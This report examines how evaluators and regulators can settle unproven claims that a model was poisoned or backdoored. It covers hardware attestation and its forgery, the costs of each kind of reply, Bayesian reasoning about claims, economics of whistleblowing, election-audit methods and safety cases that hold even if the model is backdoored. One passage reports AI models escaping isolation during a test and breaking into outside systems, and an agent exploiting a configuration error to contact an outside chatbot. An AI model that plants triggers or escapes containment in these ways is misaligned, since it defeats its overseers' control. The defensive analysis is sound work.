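#### Several manufacturers

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' systems, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. A forger would then have to break all of them. Using several systems makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because breaking any one of them is enough to expose the weights and the test questions.

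The extra protection from using several brands of processor is also smaller than it looks if one company owns all the machines. TEE.fail works against both Intel and AMD hardware because they share a weakness in memory encryption. Two independent hosts would therefore protect better against a dishonest developer than two brands of processor in the developer's own building. Several brands may still help in disputes between governments. Chinese officials who suspect NVIDIA of hiding backdoors in its chips are unlikely to accept an attestation that depends on NVIDIA alone.

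#### Revoking stolen keys

Manufacturers publish lists of revoked certificates, and a verifier should reject any report from a chip whose certificate is listed. With Sakurai's scheme, the organisation can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Both methods depend on someone noticing the theft, and a developer that steals a key from its own server has no reason to report it.

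Revocation also creates a problem for honest users of the same chip. A thief could sign a report today and claim that it is a year old, so once the theft is known, nobody can tell from the signatures alone which old reports are genuine. A public log helps, because the thief cannot have forged a report that was logged before they had access to the machine.

#### Forgery by the accuser

Accusers can forge attestations as well. In the third step of *Attestable Audits*, users receive an attestation with each answer, which they can show to a regulator if the model misbehaves. A dishonest user with a compromised server could make up an answer with the wrong dose, copy the hospital model's hash from the public log, and sign an attestation that the model wrote the answer. Regulators should therefore ask accusers, as well as developers, where their attestations came from, and try the same prompt themselves.

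### Sound attestations of the wrong thing

A genuine attestation can have no bearing on the accusation. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", because the hardware will sign a report about software whether it is safe or has a backdoor. The table assumes that nobody has forged anything.

| Accusation about the hospital model | What the attestation contributes |
|---|---|
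| The company had a different model tested | The hash of the tested weights, which the hospital can compare with the model it uses |
| Someone changed the grading program | The hash of the program that ran, which the regulator can compare with the approved version |
| The company paid the auditors to write an easy test | Nothing, unless someone independent examines the test |
| The company trained the model on the test questions | Nothing about training; the inflated score is a correct record of the run |
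| The model has a backdoor | Nothing, unless the test happened to include the trigger |

An attested run, like a zero-knowledge proof, could have shown which version of Llama 4 was ranked on the leaderboard, but not whether Meta had trained on benchmark questions, as it was accused of doing. Checking that accusation would require an attestation of the training run, which PAL\*M can produce in principle, and a search of the training data for the questions.

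In *Attestable Audits*, the score is whatever the auditors' program reports, so a program that always printed 95% would receive a valid attestation of 95%. Keeping the tests secret stops the company from training on the questions, but it also means the hospital must trust that the regulator has read the code.

Imamura warns that a developer may also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, and recommends that whoever relies on the result specify the test in advance. That prevents the developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer could still test many models and publish only the best result unless every run also had to appear in the log.

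### Doubt about earlier attestations

A published attack lets accusers cast doubt even on genuine attestations. After TEE.fail, anyone can say that the hospital model's attestation might be forged, and the company cannot disprove this by pointing to the signature. The same doubt applies to attestations made before the attack was published, because the affected Intel and AMD chips had the weakness when they left the factory and someone could have exploited it in secret. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since a forged report looks like a genuine one.

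Stealing a chip's signing key completely invalidates the guarantees for reports from that chip, and for any system that accepts reports from every genuine chip. An attestation from an identified machine in a guarded data centre can still be worth something, because to forge it the company would have needed help from someone inside the data centre, or access to the machine before it arrived. Some descriptions of the attacks therefore encourage too much doubt. For example, *πCreds* (2026) says that stealing a signing key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

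TEE.fail exists whether or not a company is honest, so its existence alone cannot show that a particular report is false. An accusation is more serious if the company owned the server, if nobody recorded which chip signed the report, or if the report appeared in a public log only after the dispute began. The hospital can check all three without knowing whether the model contains a backdoor.

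## What does it cost to answer a claim, and how far should an unproven one move us?

The anonymous post about the hospital model took ten minutes to write. The company could answer some versions of the claim almost for free by comparing hashes. It could also spend millions of dollars retraining the model and still not refute the claim. How much evidence the hospital should ask for depends on how likely the post is to be true, which depends partly on how often people make such claims about models that nobody has tampered with.

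### A ladder of replies

| Reply | Question it can answer | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hashes | Did the file change after the audit? | No figure; minutes of computer time |
| Check logs | Did the test run as the auditors described? | No figure for the review |
| Scan the model | Does it have a backdoor of a kind the scanner can recognise? | No standard price |
| Repeat the evaluation | Does the model earn the same score again? | About $800 for one agent on a group of benchmarks; about $40,000 for nine models on nine benchmarks |
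| Retrain | Do the listed data and code produce a similar model? | $8–14 million for a modest model; estimates for frontier models run from $50 million to $1.5 billion |

Checking logs takes more work than comparing hashes because someone has to understand what the logs record. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) released 2.5 billion tokens of logs from 21,730 test runs of AI agents. With a language model's help, they reviewed the logs for four of their nine benchmarks and found agents that had looked up the answers online. They also found an accidental data leak in one agent's set-up that invalidated its results and that an outsider could easily have mistaken for cheating.

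At the prices Kapoor and colleagues list, having a model read all the logs once would have cost about $250 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or $37,500 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. People would then have had to check its findings.

Human review may also be the main expense in scanning a model. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security about scanning ordinary software for flaws. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan. A backdoor scanner should produce far fewer findings, but someone still has to work out whether each one is a planted trigger or a natural one.

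Repeating an evaluation has the best-documented costs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their whole leaderboard. Using the leaderboard's records, Ndzomga (2026) calculates in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that testing one agent on a selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks typically cost about $800. A single run on one benchmark, however, could cost as much as $2,829. One repeat may be weak evidence, because agents' scores vary from run to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

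Ndzomga found that evaluators could drop 44% to 70% of the tasks and still rank agents in nearly the same order. The shortened tests predicted an agent's actual score much less reliably. They could therefore help settle a dispute about which of two models is better, but not one about whether a model really scored 90%.

Repeating an evaluation can also give a different score when nobody has tampered. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents' results depend on how much computation the tester allows, so a fair repeat has to use the original limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model but keep its name, without telling users, so an evaluator who returns months later may be testing a different model.

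Retraining costs much more. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates $8–14 million for a usable but not leading model on NVIDIA's H100 chips, or $19–32 million on the older A100. For frontier models, Hugging Face gives $50–100 million, while *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates in the hundreds of millions for a 2026 training programme. A scenario model in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts from about $1.5 billion for a single run. These outside estimates don't all count the same things, but even the lowest would make retraining too expensive as a routine reply to tampering claims.

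Retraining would also be a poor reply to the anonymous post, because a new model trained on the same data would learn from any planted documents. To remove those documents first, the company would have to find them, and it would then already have the evidence of tampering.

### How far a bare claim should move us

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody knows how often people tamper with models or make false claims about them. Suppose that 1% of models like the hospital's have been tampered with, and that someone makes a tampering claim about 50% of those models and 5% of clean ones. The chance that a model has been tampered with, given a claim, is then

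(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

The top of the fraction is the share of all models that are both tampered with and accused, and the bottom is the share that are accused. The table applies the same numbers to 10,000 models, assuming a scanner that catches 80% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| What the hospital knows | Tampered models | Clean models | Chance of tampering |
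|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Someone has made a claim | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| Someone has made a claim, and the scan is clean | 10 | 470 | 2% |
| Someone has made a claim, and the scanner raises an alarm | 40 | 25 | 62% |
| Someone has made a claim, but clean models attract claims as often as tampered ones | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |

A claim raises the odds of tampering tenfold here because tampered models are ten times as likely to attract one. How alarming the claim sounds doesn't matter unless false claims tend to sound less alarming than true ones. If half of all clean models come to attract false claims, the hospital learns nothing from a claim, and the chance of tampering goes back to 1%.

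A careful listener would then ignore bare claims, including the 50 that are true. False claims can therefore cause honest accusers to be ignored, without persuading anyone. They also make it less reassuring that a model has not been accused. With the original numbers, such a model has only a 0.5% chance of having been tampered with, but when claims are equally common for clean and tampered models, the absence of a claim is no evidence that a model is clean.

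The result depends heavily on the starting probability. A claim that multiplies the odds by ten would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1%, and a 10% chance to about 53%. A buyer who already distrusts a developer and one who trusts it can therefore read the same post, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to use the model.

How much a clean result should lower our estimate also depends on how often the scanner catches tampering. Real scanners do well on some simple backdoors and badly on others. If this one caught only 20% of tampered models, a clean result would lower the chance of tampering only from 9% to 8%.

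Repeated claims are easy to overrate. If three people independently noticed something wrong, each claim could raise the odds tenfold, and together they would raise a 1% chance to 91%. But if one person wrote all three posts, or two of the posters were repeating the first, the hospital has only one independent claim and should keep its estimate at 9%.

These probabilities can help the hospital decide which reply is worth paying for. If a tampered model would do $2 million of harm, the claim raises the expected loss from $20,000 to about $183,000. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, a scan that catches 80% of tampered models would prevent about $147,000 of that loss. Repeating the benchmark for $800 would prevent almost none of it, because a backdoored model would probably get the same score as before. Retraining would cost more than the $2 million of harm.

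The same calculation makes the hospital easy to exploit. If the hospital follows these numbers, ten minutes' work by an anonymous author can make it willing to spend tens of thousands of dollars.

### When a listener can believe an unverifiable report

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. The classic model, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), has a well-informed sender and a receiver who must decide what to do. If their interests differ somewhat, the sender can still convey useful but imprecise information. For example, if the hospital asked for an exact probability of tampering, an engineer who is more cautious than the hospital might exaggerate. The hospital might still be able to trust the engineer's choice between "worrying" and "probably fine".

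Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. If sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything and be believed. If one's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing from the message. A nurse who wants patients to get the right dose has much the same interests as the hospital, so her word is evidence even without proof. A rival that wants the hospital to drop the model would make the same claim whether or not it was true. When a post is anonymous, the hospital can't tell which of them wrote it.

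Ignoring all such posts might reduce false claims, since a bluffer who wants to influence the hospital would have no reason to write one. But if the hospital then began to trust the remaining claims, bluffers would have a reason to post again. Some accusers also don't need the hospital to believe them, because they benefit if investors or the public do.

Honest accusers who report in private can also face retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model a witness whom a wrongdoer can threaten to punish. If the authorities always intervene after a report and never without one, an intervention reveals that the witness talked. The wrongdoer can then credibly threaten retaliation in advance, and the reports stop. The authorities can learn more by responding less predictably, for example by sometimes intervening when nobody has reported.

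For AI, this suggests that a regulator should inspect some developers at random as well as after tip-offs. A contractor who reported a colleague for planting a backdoor would then be harder to identify, because the inspectors might have come anyway. Random inspections would not protect someone whose public post contains details that only a few people knew.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in phone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the workers had said, so anyone could plausibly deny having complained. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from a rate of 1.5%, and reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%, from 9.9%.

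The method lets an organisation estimate how common a problem is and where to look for it. It can't prove an individual case, because some of the recorded complaints are false by design. An AI developer could use the method to ask staff whether they had seen anyone alter training data, but a recorded "yes" would only be a reason to investigate. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* found in laboratory experiments that false accusations slightly biased the results.

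Severe penalties can also make accusations less informative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models a system in which the authorities combine several people's accusations to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence. When the penalty is severe, an offender has reason to avoid wronging many people, so a witness with a genuine complaint is less likely to have others who can back it up. But witnesses are more willing to speak when they expect others to join them. Their reports therefore depend more on what they expect others to say than on what they saw, and in extreme cases become almost uninformative.

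In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) propose reducing the penalty as one remedy. Their model concerns people who commit repeated offences against witnesses, so it applies only loosely to AI. Still, it is a reason to answer an unproven claim with a modest step, such as having staff check every dose for a month, rather than a ban. A dishonest rival also has less to gain from a modest step.

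### When silence looks guilty

When a company could easily prove its innocence but won't, people have reason to suspect it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the reasoning in 1981 for cases where people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose restaurants can choose whether to display their hygiene scores. Those with the best scores display them, so customers expect the rest to be worse than average. The best of the remaining restaurants then do better by displaying theirs, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst stay silent.

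In practice, it often stops early. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could disclose information to another or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Accused companies may therefore avoid suspicion by staying silent more often than the theory predicts.

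The hospital's suspicion should depend on which proof the company refuses to give. Suppose someone claims that the weights changed after the audit, and the hospital puts the chance at 9% before asking the company for a hash. If 95% of companies with unchanged weights would provide one, but only 10% of those with altered weights would, a refusal raises the chance to about 65%. Now suppose the hospital instead asks the company to retrain its model, which 1% of innocent companies and no guilty ones would do. A refusal then leaves the chance at about 9%. These numbers are invented too, but the contrast holds whenever one proof is easy to provide and the other is ruinously expensive.

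A company can have an innocent reason to refuse even a fairly easy request. Its logs may contain patients' data or trade secrets, and a small company may never have kept logs. A confidential review removes some of these reasons, so refusing one is more suspicious than refusing to publish the logs.

The same reasoning should apply to accusers. If someone says they know the trigger and has a safe, private way to disclose it but still refuses, the hospital has a reason to doubt them.

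### Making false claims expensive

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of situations between cheap talk and provable facts, in which people can lie but face some burden for doing so. Requirements to post a deposit, name the accuser or supply evidence are meant to increase that burden, but they also burden people who tell the truth. They help only if they discourage many more false claims than honest ones.

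Suppose accusers had to pay a deposit, which they would lose if an investigation didn't support them, and this stopped 90% of false claims and half of the true ones. With the earlier numbers, people would accuse 25 of the 100 tampered models and about 50 of the 9,900 clean ones. The chance that a claim was true would rise from 9% to 34%, but the number of tampered models that nobody warned about would also rise, from 50 to 75.

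A real deposit could work less well than that. If an honest accuser has a 30% chance of proving her case, she can expect to lose 70% of her deposit on average, which isn't much less than the full deposit a bluffer would lose. A nurse might be unable to afford a $1,000 deposit, while a rival hoping to win a large contract would hardly notice it. Deposits make most sense for claims that a test can settle, because honest accusers can then expect their money back.

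Requiring accusers to give their names puts their reputations at risk only if they can't easily invent new names. The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, faced this problem when they began receiving many AI-written reports of security flaws that didn't exist. According to the Linux news site LWN, they required people reporting flaws to declare whether they had used AI, but people soon stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. In early 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for finding real flaws.

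An employee has much more to lose from being identified than someone with a disposable account. Researchers who studied 216 fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors, the media or the main financial regulator had. Insiders at an AI company may be just as important, because outsiders rarely see the training data. Requiring accusers to give their names would therefore deter some of the best-informed ones but do little to stop people with disposable accounts.

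In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) tested legal protection for accusers in a laboratory experiment. Participants played an employer who could break the rules, an employee who could report it, and a prosecutor who could investigate. The employer could dismiss any employee the rules did not protect. If reporting brought protection, less productive employees had a reason to make false reports, because the employer would want to dismiss them anyway.

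When employees were protected for making any report, they reported more wrongdoing but also made more unfounded claims. Prosecutors became less responsive to reports, and employers behaved no better than when employees had no protection, contrary to the researchers' prediction. When employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing, they made far fewer unfounded claims and employers behaved better.

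That looks like a strong argument for protecting only accusers who turn out to be right, provided investigations can uncover the truth. But an employee might correctly report a backdoor that no scanner can find, and under the stricter rule she could lose her job for it. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that laws in countries such as the United States and Britain instead protect employees who reasonably believed their claims. For tampering claims, that standard seems safer, even though it will protect some people who are wrong.

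Requiring evidence has the same weakness if everyone must meet one standard. Asking for a working trigger would exclude a contractor who saw a colleague planting documents but never learned the trigger. She could still give dates, file names or the name of the system her colleague used. A sensible rule would be to ask accusers for what they could be expected to know, and to use what they provide to decide how much work the defender should put into a reply. A post with no details might justify comparing hashes, while a file name and a date might justify searching the training data.

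### Wearing down a small evaluator

Someone could stop an evaluator's work by making more claims than the evaluator can answer, even if nobody believes them. If answering each claim meant repeating an $800 evaluation, answering 50 would cost as much as the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard did.

Nobody appears to have documented a campaign like this against an AI evaluator, but the curl project's experience shows how the pressure can build even when most reporters mean well. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the project's lead developer, describes a seven-person security team receiving three or four reports a week. Judging a report could take anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people. In one particularly bad week in October 2026, about ten new reports arrived each day, and Stenberg spent most of the week on them (Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's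 week] October 24, 2026*). If each report took four hours of work, ten a day would keep five people busy full-time.

*High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, describes how the obviously false reports had largely disappeared by then. About 15% to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI-written reports. But there were about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the better ones took longer to judge because the team could no longer dismiss them at a glance.

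In November 2026 an Anthropic AI scanner that curl had asked to join sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and the team had to examine all of them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three of the others were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

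An evaluator in this position could stop accepting tampering claims for a while. curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, as announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). This gave the team a rest, but anyone who found a serious flaw that month had to wait until August to report it. Stenberg rejects a permanent version of this policy, arguing in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring reports because AI helped to write them would leave users exposed to real flaws.

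Another option is to share the work. Since late October 2026, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw. An AI evaluator that published every tampering claim before checking it would also risk spreading false ones.

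An evaluator can also use one good record to answer many claims. Publishing a file's hash, for example, lets them answer everyone who says that the file changed, without extra work for each accuser. Hugging Face makes a similar case for publishing detailed results in a shared format, because companies, academics and auditors often pay separately for much the same tests. Evaluators would have to withhold any details that revealed secret test questions.

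Cheaper AI labour helps both sides, though unequally. Accusers can use it to write hundreds of plausible claims, and defenders can use it to read logs or test suspected triggers. But human judgement is still needed. Some of the fixes that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work through an overlong report and write the fix themselves.

AI labour is most useful to a defender when the claim is specific. Software could test a thousand named drugs overnight, but if a thousand posts said only that the model had a hidden trigger, it would have no input to try. Specific claims are therefore getting easier to answer, while vague ones are getting easier to make but no easier to refute. An evaluator with a small budget has good reason to ask for a checkable detail before committing staff time, although some honest accusers won't have one.

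## How can evaluations be built so that an accusation can be settled?

Election officials have dealt with tampering claims, many of them false, for far longer than AI evaluators have. The best voting systems let people check a result without trusting the machine that counted the votes, so officials don't have to prove that nobody tampered with the machine. Evaluators can do the same for only some claims about AI models.

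### What elections can teach

Some touchscreen voting machines keep votes only in electronic memory. If someone alleges that hackers changed the software, officials can inspect the code, but they have no separate record of the votes to count. Rivest and Wack proposed avoiding such machines in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006). In a software-independent system, an unnoticed change to the software cannot alter the outcome without leaving signs that people could detect. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner meet this standard because people can recount the paper.

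The published version, Rivest's *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (2008), sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Rivest also explains why testing can't replace this verification. Officials could cast practice votes on some machines on election day, but a voter might secretly signal to malicious software that an election is real, like a trigger in a language model.

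Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, reach a similar conclusion about ballot-marking devices, which are computers that print a completed paper ballot. They calculate that the usual tests cannot reliably detect faults that change an election's outcome, partly because voters can use the device in so many ways.

Ballot-marking devices also exposed a gap in the idea of software independence. Rivest counted them as software-independent because alert voters could notice a wrong printout. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) object in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that noticing is not enough. A voter who selects one candidate and gets a ballot for another cannot prove it, because nobody else saw the screen, so officials can't tell whether she is right, mistaken or lying.

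Appel and colleagues therefore propose two stricter requirements. A voting system is contestable if it can produce public evidence that an outcome is untrustworthy whenever faulty software makes that outcome wrong. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome, whatever happened to the software. Without defensibility, malicious people can falsely claim that a system malfunctioned, and officials can't disprove it. The hospital's audit has neither property when the claim is about a backdoor.

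#### Checking a sample

Election officials can often confirm a correct result without recounting every ballot. In a risk-limiting audit, they inspect randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted them all by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

Suppose a town reports 55,000 votes for Adams and 45,000 for Baker. Moving one vote from Adams to Baker reduces the margin by two, so at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%, must be wrong if Adams did not really win. Auditors compare randomly chosen ballots with the machine's record of each one. If 5% of the records are wrong, the chance that 59 ballots all match is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Appel and colleagues give a slightly more cautious rule for a 5% risk limit, dividing 7 by the margin. The rule gives 70 ballots for this 10% margin and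 700 for a 1% margin.

The audit only has to show that there were too few errors to change the winner, not that every vote was counted correctly. It depends on paper records that nobody has altered, and it can't detect a device that printed the wrong choice.

#### Settling a dispute between a voter and the authority

Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2020), in *Dispute Resolution in Voting*, consider two disputes about recorded ballots. In one, a voter says she cast a ballot and the election authority says she did not. In the other, the authority has recorded a ballot for her that she says she never cast. They define four guarantees that protect both sides:

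- A voter who finds that the authority left out her ballot can prove that the authority is at fault.
- A voter who finds a ballot that she didn't cast can prove that too.
- By the end of the election, the authority has correctly recorded her ballot or there is evidence against the authority.
- Nobody can produce convincing evidence against an honest authority.

The verdict must depend only on public information and the evidence collected for the dispute, so that everyone who applies the rule reaches the same answer. Basin and colleagues count honest errors by the authority as "dishonesty", so a verdict against the authority establishes a failure but not a motive. The third guarantee requires strong assumptions, for example that certain messages always arrive. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) lists as an open problem whether any voting system can settle every dispute with the evidence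 it produces.

The hospital might similarly claim that the model wrote a wrong dose in a letter, while the company says the model never produced that letter. If the company signs every answer and the hospital signs every request, neither can later invent or deny an exchange.

### A model has no paper ballot

A hand-marked ballot is good evidence because the voter made it without any software, and it contains everything needed for a recount. The saved answers from a benchmark are similar, since anyone with the answer key can grade them again. But a backdoor claim is about what a model would do with inputs that nobody has tried, so no independent record exists to recount. Asking the model about its intentions doesn't create one, because a backdoored model could give the same reply as a clean model.

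Evaluators can therefore make an audit that others can challenge and they can defend when the dispute is about which file they tested or how they marked an answer, but not when it is about whether a language model has no hidden behaviour.

Rivest's principle is still useful because people can check many of a model's results without knowing whether anyone tampered with the model. For example, a doctor's prescription records the correct dose independently of the model, so people can check the dose in a discharge letter against it, just as they can check a vote count against paper ballots. No similar record shows whether the letter's advice is complete.

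### Benchmarks that can answer an accusation

Suppose the hospital requires a score of at least 80% on a benchmark of 2,000 questions, and the auditors report 90%. Someone then claims that the grading program was rigged. If the true score is below 80%, more than a tenth of the answers must have the wrong mark. A second party who re-marks 29 randomly chosen answers would then have less than a 5% chance of finding no wrong marks. If all 29 marks are right, the claim that rigged grading hid a failing score becomes hard to believe.

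The auditors must publish a hash of all the answers and marks before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise they could correct the selected marks and leave the others alone. Election officials often roll dice in public to choose which ballots to check, and evaluators could do the same.

To check which model wrote the answers, the second party has to run the model again with the same weights and settings, because re-marking the answers doesn't show this. The two sides should agree beforehand how much the scores may differ, because once they have seen the new score, each can choose a tolerance that suits it. If the model's true score is 90%, a repeat on 400 randomly chosen questions will usually fall within about three percentage points of it.

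Settling a claim that a developer trained on the test questions takes more preparation. A maintainer can randomly split the questions into two halves, publish one and hold back the other. Because the split is random, a model that wasn't trained on the published half should score about the same on both. With 1,000 questions in each half and a true score of 80%, a gap of more than 3.5 points would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. A much larger gap would suggest that the model had learned from the published half, but it wouldn't show whether the developer intended this. Held-back questions would have let outsiders test the rumour about Llama 4.

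The maintainer should publish a hash of the held-back half as well. This protects the developer, because the maintainer can't substitute harder questions after learning whose model is being tested.

If the scores on the two halves match, an accuser can still say that someone leaked both. The best answer is a third set of questions, written after the developer has published a hash of the finished weights, so that the model can't have been trained on them. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the maintainer should also try them on older models for comparison. Held-back questions may not be reusable once an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could save them and train the next model on them.

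### Audits that keep their evidence

The auditors should calculate the hash of the weights from the copy they are about to test, and publish it before the first test. If the company supplies the hash, the auditors have to trust that it matches the file.

The auditors' logs should include every prompt, answer and mark, the model's settings, and any test they abandoned or repeated. Under the timing rule from Basin and colleagues, the evidence for settling a dispute should exist by the end of the audit. On that day, the auditors could give an encrypted copy of the logs to a third party and publish its hash. The third party should keep the logs for as long as the hospital uses the model, plus a period for complaints.

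A second evaluator makes it harder to claim convincingly that the company bribed the auditors. The hospital or a regulator should choose the second evaluator, and the two teams should finish their tests before they compare results. The protection is much weaker if both teams depend on the company for future work. Publishing who paid the evaluators, what access they had and who could veto their report would let outsiders judge how independent they were.

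### Safety cases that allow for tampering

The company might argue for the hospital model's safety in this way:

1. The model gave the correct dose on 10,000 test notes.
2. The hospital uses the same weights that the auditors tested.
3. Nobody tampered with the model, so it will do as well in use as it did in the test.
4. Patients will therefore very rarely receive letters with the wrong dose.

The company can support the first two statements with logs and hashes, but it can't prove the third. Even an anonymous post can draw attention to this existing weakness.

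A better argument would rest on limits that work even if the model has a backdoor:

1. Separate software compares every dose in a letter with the prescription and blocks any letter that doesn't match.
2. The model has no means of changing the prescription or the checking software.
3. A doctor reads and signs every letter.
4. Staff regularly insert wrong doses to measure how many the software and the doctors catch.

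Suppose the post is true and the model writes the wrong dose in every letter that mentions the drug, 200 a month. If the software blocks 99% of them and doctors catch half of the rest, about one wrong letter a month will reach a patient. The hospital may decide that this is too many, but it can measure and improve both rates without finding out whether the post is true.

The calculation could be too optimistic. Doctors may read less carefully once they know software has checked the letter. A poisoner who knows how the software works could choose an error it tends to miss, such as the right number with the wrong unit. Staff should therefore test the hardest-to-catch errors they can think of as well as typical ones. The limits cover only doses, so the hospital needs a separate argument for other harms.

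An accuser could then claim that someone tampered with the checking software. That claim is much easier to investigate, because the software is a short, ordinary program that an examiner can read and rebuild.

OpenAI already relies on limits of this kind during research. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company says it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without internet access, inside three layers of isolation, and monitors all their output. A central system can stop that output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function.

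Limits can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation during a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. A safety case should therefore include how often staff test each limit and what happens if one fails.

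#### When does a claim count against a safety case?

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of a safety case. It may be evidence against the conclusion, such as a letter with a wrong dose. It may show that a piece of evidence is unreliable, for example because someone changed the grading program. It may also show that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, for example because the test notes included no rare drugs. Once a defeater is recorded, the people responsible for the safety case must answer it or explain why they accept the remaining doubt.

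A language model may have a backdoor that no test has found, and every safety case for a language model should list this from the start as a defeater, meaning a reason the case could be wrong. An anonymous post that only asserts "this model is poisoned" adds nothing to that defeater. If every such post counted as a new defeater, anyone could delay a launch indefinitely by writing more posts.

An unproven claim should count as a new defeater if it would undermine a particular step of the argument, the safety case doesn't already address that possibility, and there is some reason to take it seriously. A file name, a date or a plausible account from someone with access to the training data should be reason enough.

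The same claim can therefore count against one safety case and not another. The company's first argument depends on the model being free of tampering, so an engineer's account of planted documents would be a defeater even if she never learned the trigger. Her account wouldn't undermine the second argument's conclusion about doses, because that argument already assumes the model may be poisoned. The company would still have to investigate, since the documents might have taught the model something other than wrong doses.

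### A procedure for handling a claim

Someone other than the accuser and the defender should handle the claim, such as a regulator or an evaluator who did not work on the original audit. The handler could follow five steps:

1. **Intake.** Record the exact claim, its date and what it says someone altered. Group copies of the same claim together, and offer the accuser a confidential way to reply.
2. **Evidence.** Ask the accuser for details that someone in their position could be expected to know. Tell the defender to preserve its data and logs, and to give the handler their hashes that day. Give both sides a deadline.
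3. **Checks.** Start with the cheapest check that could settle the claim. Before each one, write down which results would support the claim and which would count against it.
4. **Interim measures.** While the checks continue, limit the harm that would follow if the claim were true. Choose measures that are easy to reverse and give them an end date, so that an unproven claim can't become a permanent ban.
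5. **Verdict.** Publish whether the claim is confirmed, refuted or undecidable, along with the checks and any evidence that is safe to release.

A claim is confirmed if the evidence shows that someone secretly made the alleged change. It is refuted if the evidence contradicts it as the accuser stated it. It is undecidable if neither side's evidence settles it and no practical check would. The handler should then say what new evidence would reopen the case. In any verdict, the handler should distinguish between whether a fault occurred and what caused it.

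Calling a claim undecidable may disappoint both sides, but it is better than making the handler choose between "confirmed" and "refuted". That choice would make honest accusers without proof look like liars, or honest companies look guilty because they couldn't prove their innocence.

#### The hospital's case

Suppose a second evaluator handles the anonymous post about the hospital model. She records it as a claim that someone poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor whose trigger is a drug name. She tells the company to preserve its training data and logs. She also privately asks the poster for the drug's name and how they learned it, but they don't reply.

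While she investigates, the hospital uses the model on one ward, with software checking every dose against the prescription. This measure lasts 30 days unless the handler renews it.

Comparing hashes takes minutes and confirms that the hospital has the file the auditors tested. This ensures that the next check uses the right model, but it doesn't test the claim, since poisoning would have happened before the audit. The handler then adds each of the 3,000 drugs on the hospital's list, with a standard prescription, to 20 patients' notes. The model writes 60,000 letters, and software compares the doses. This would cost less than $30, assuming 400 tokens a letter and the price that Schnabl and colleagues reported for a small model on a graphics processor.

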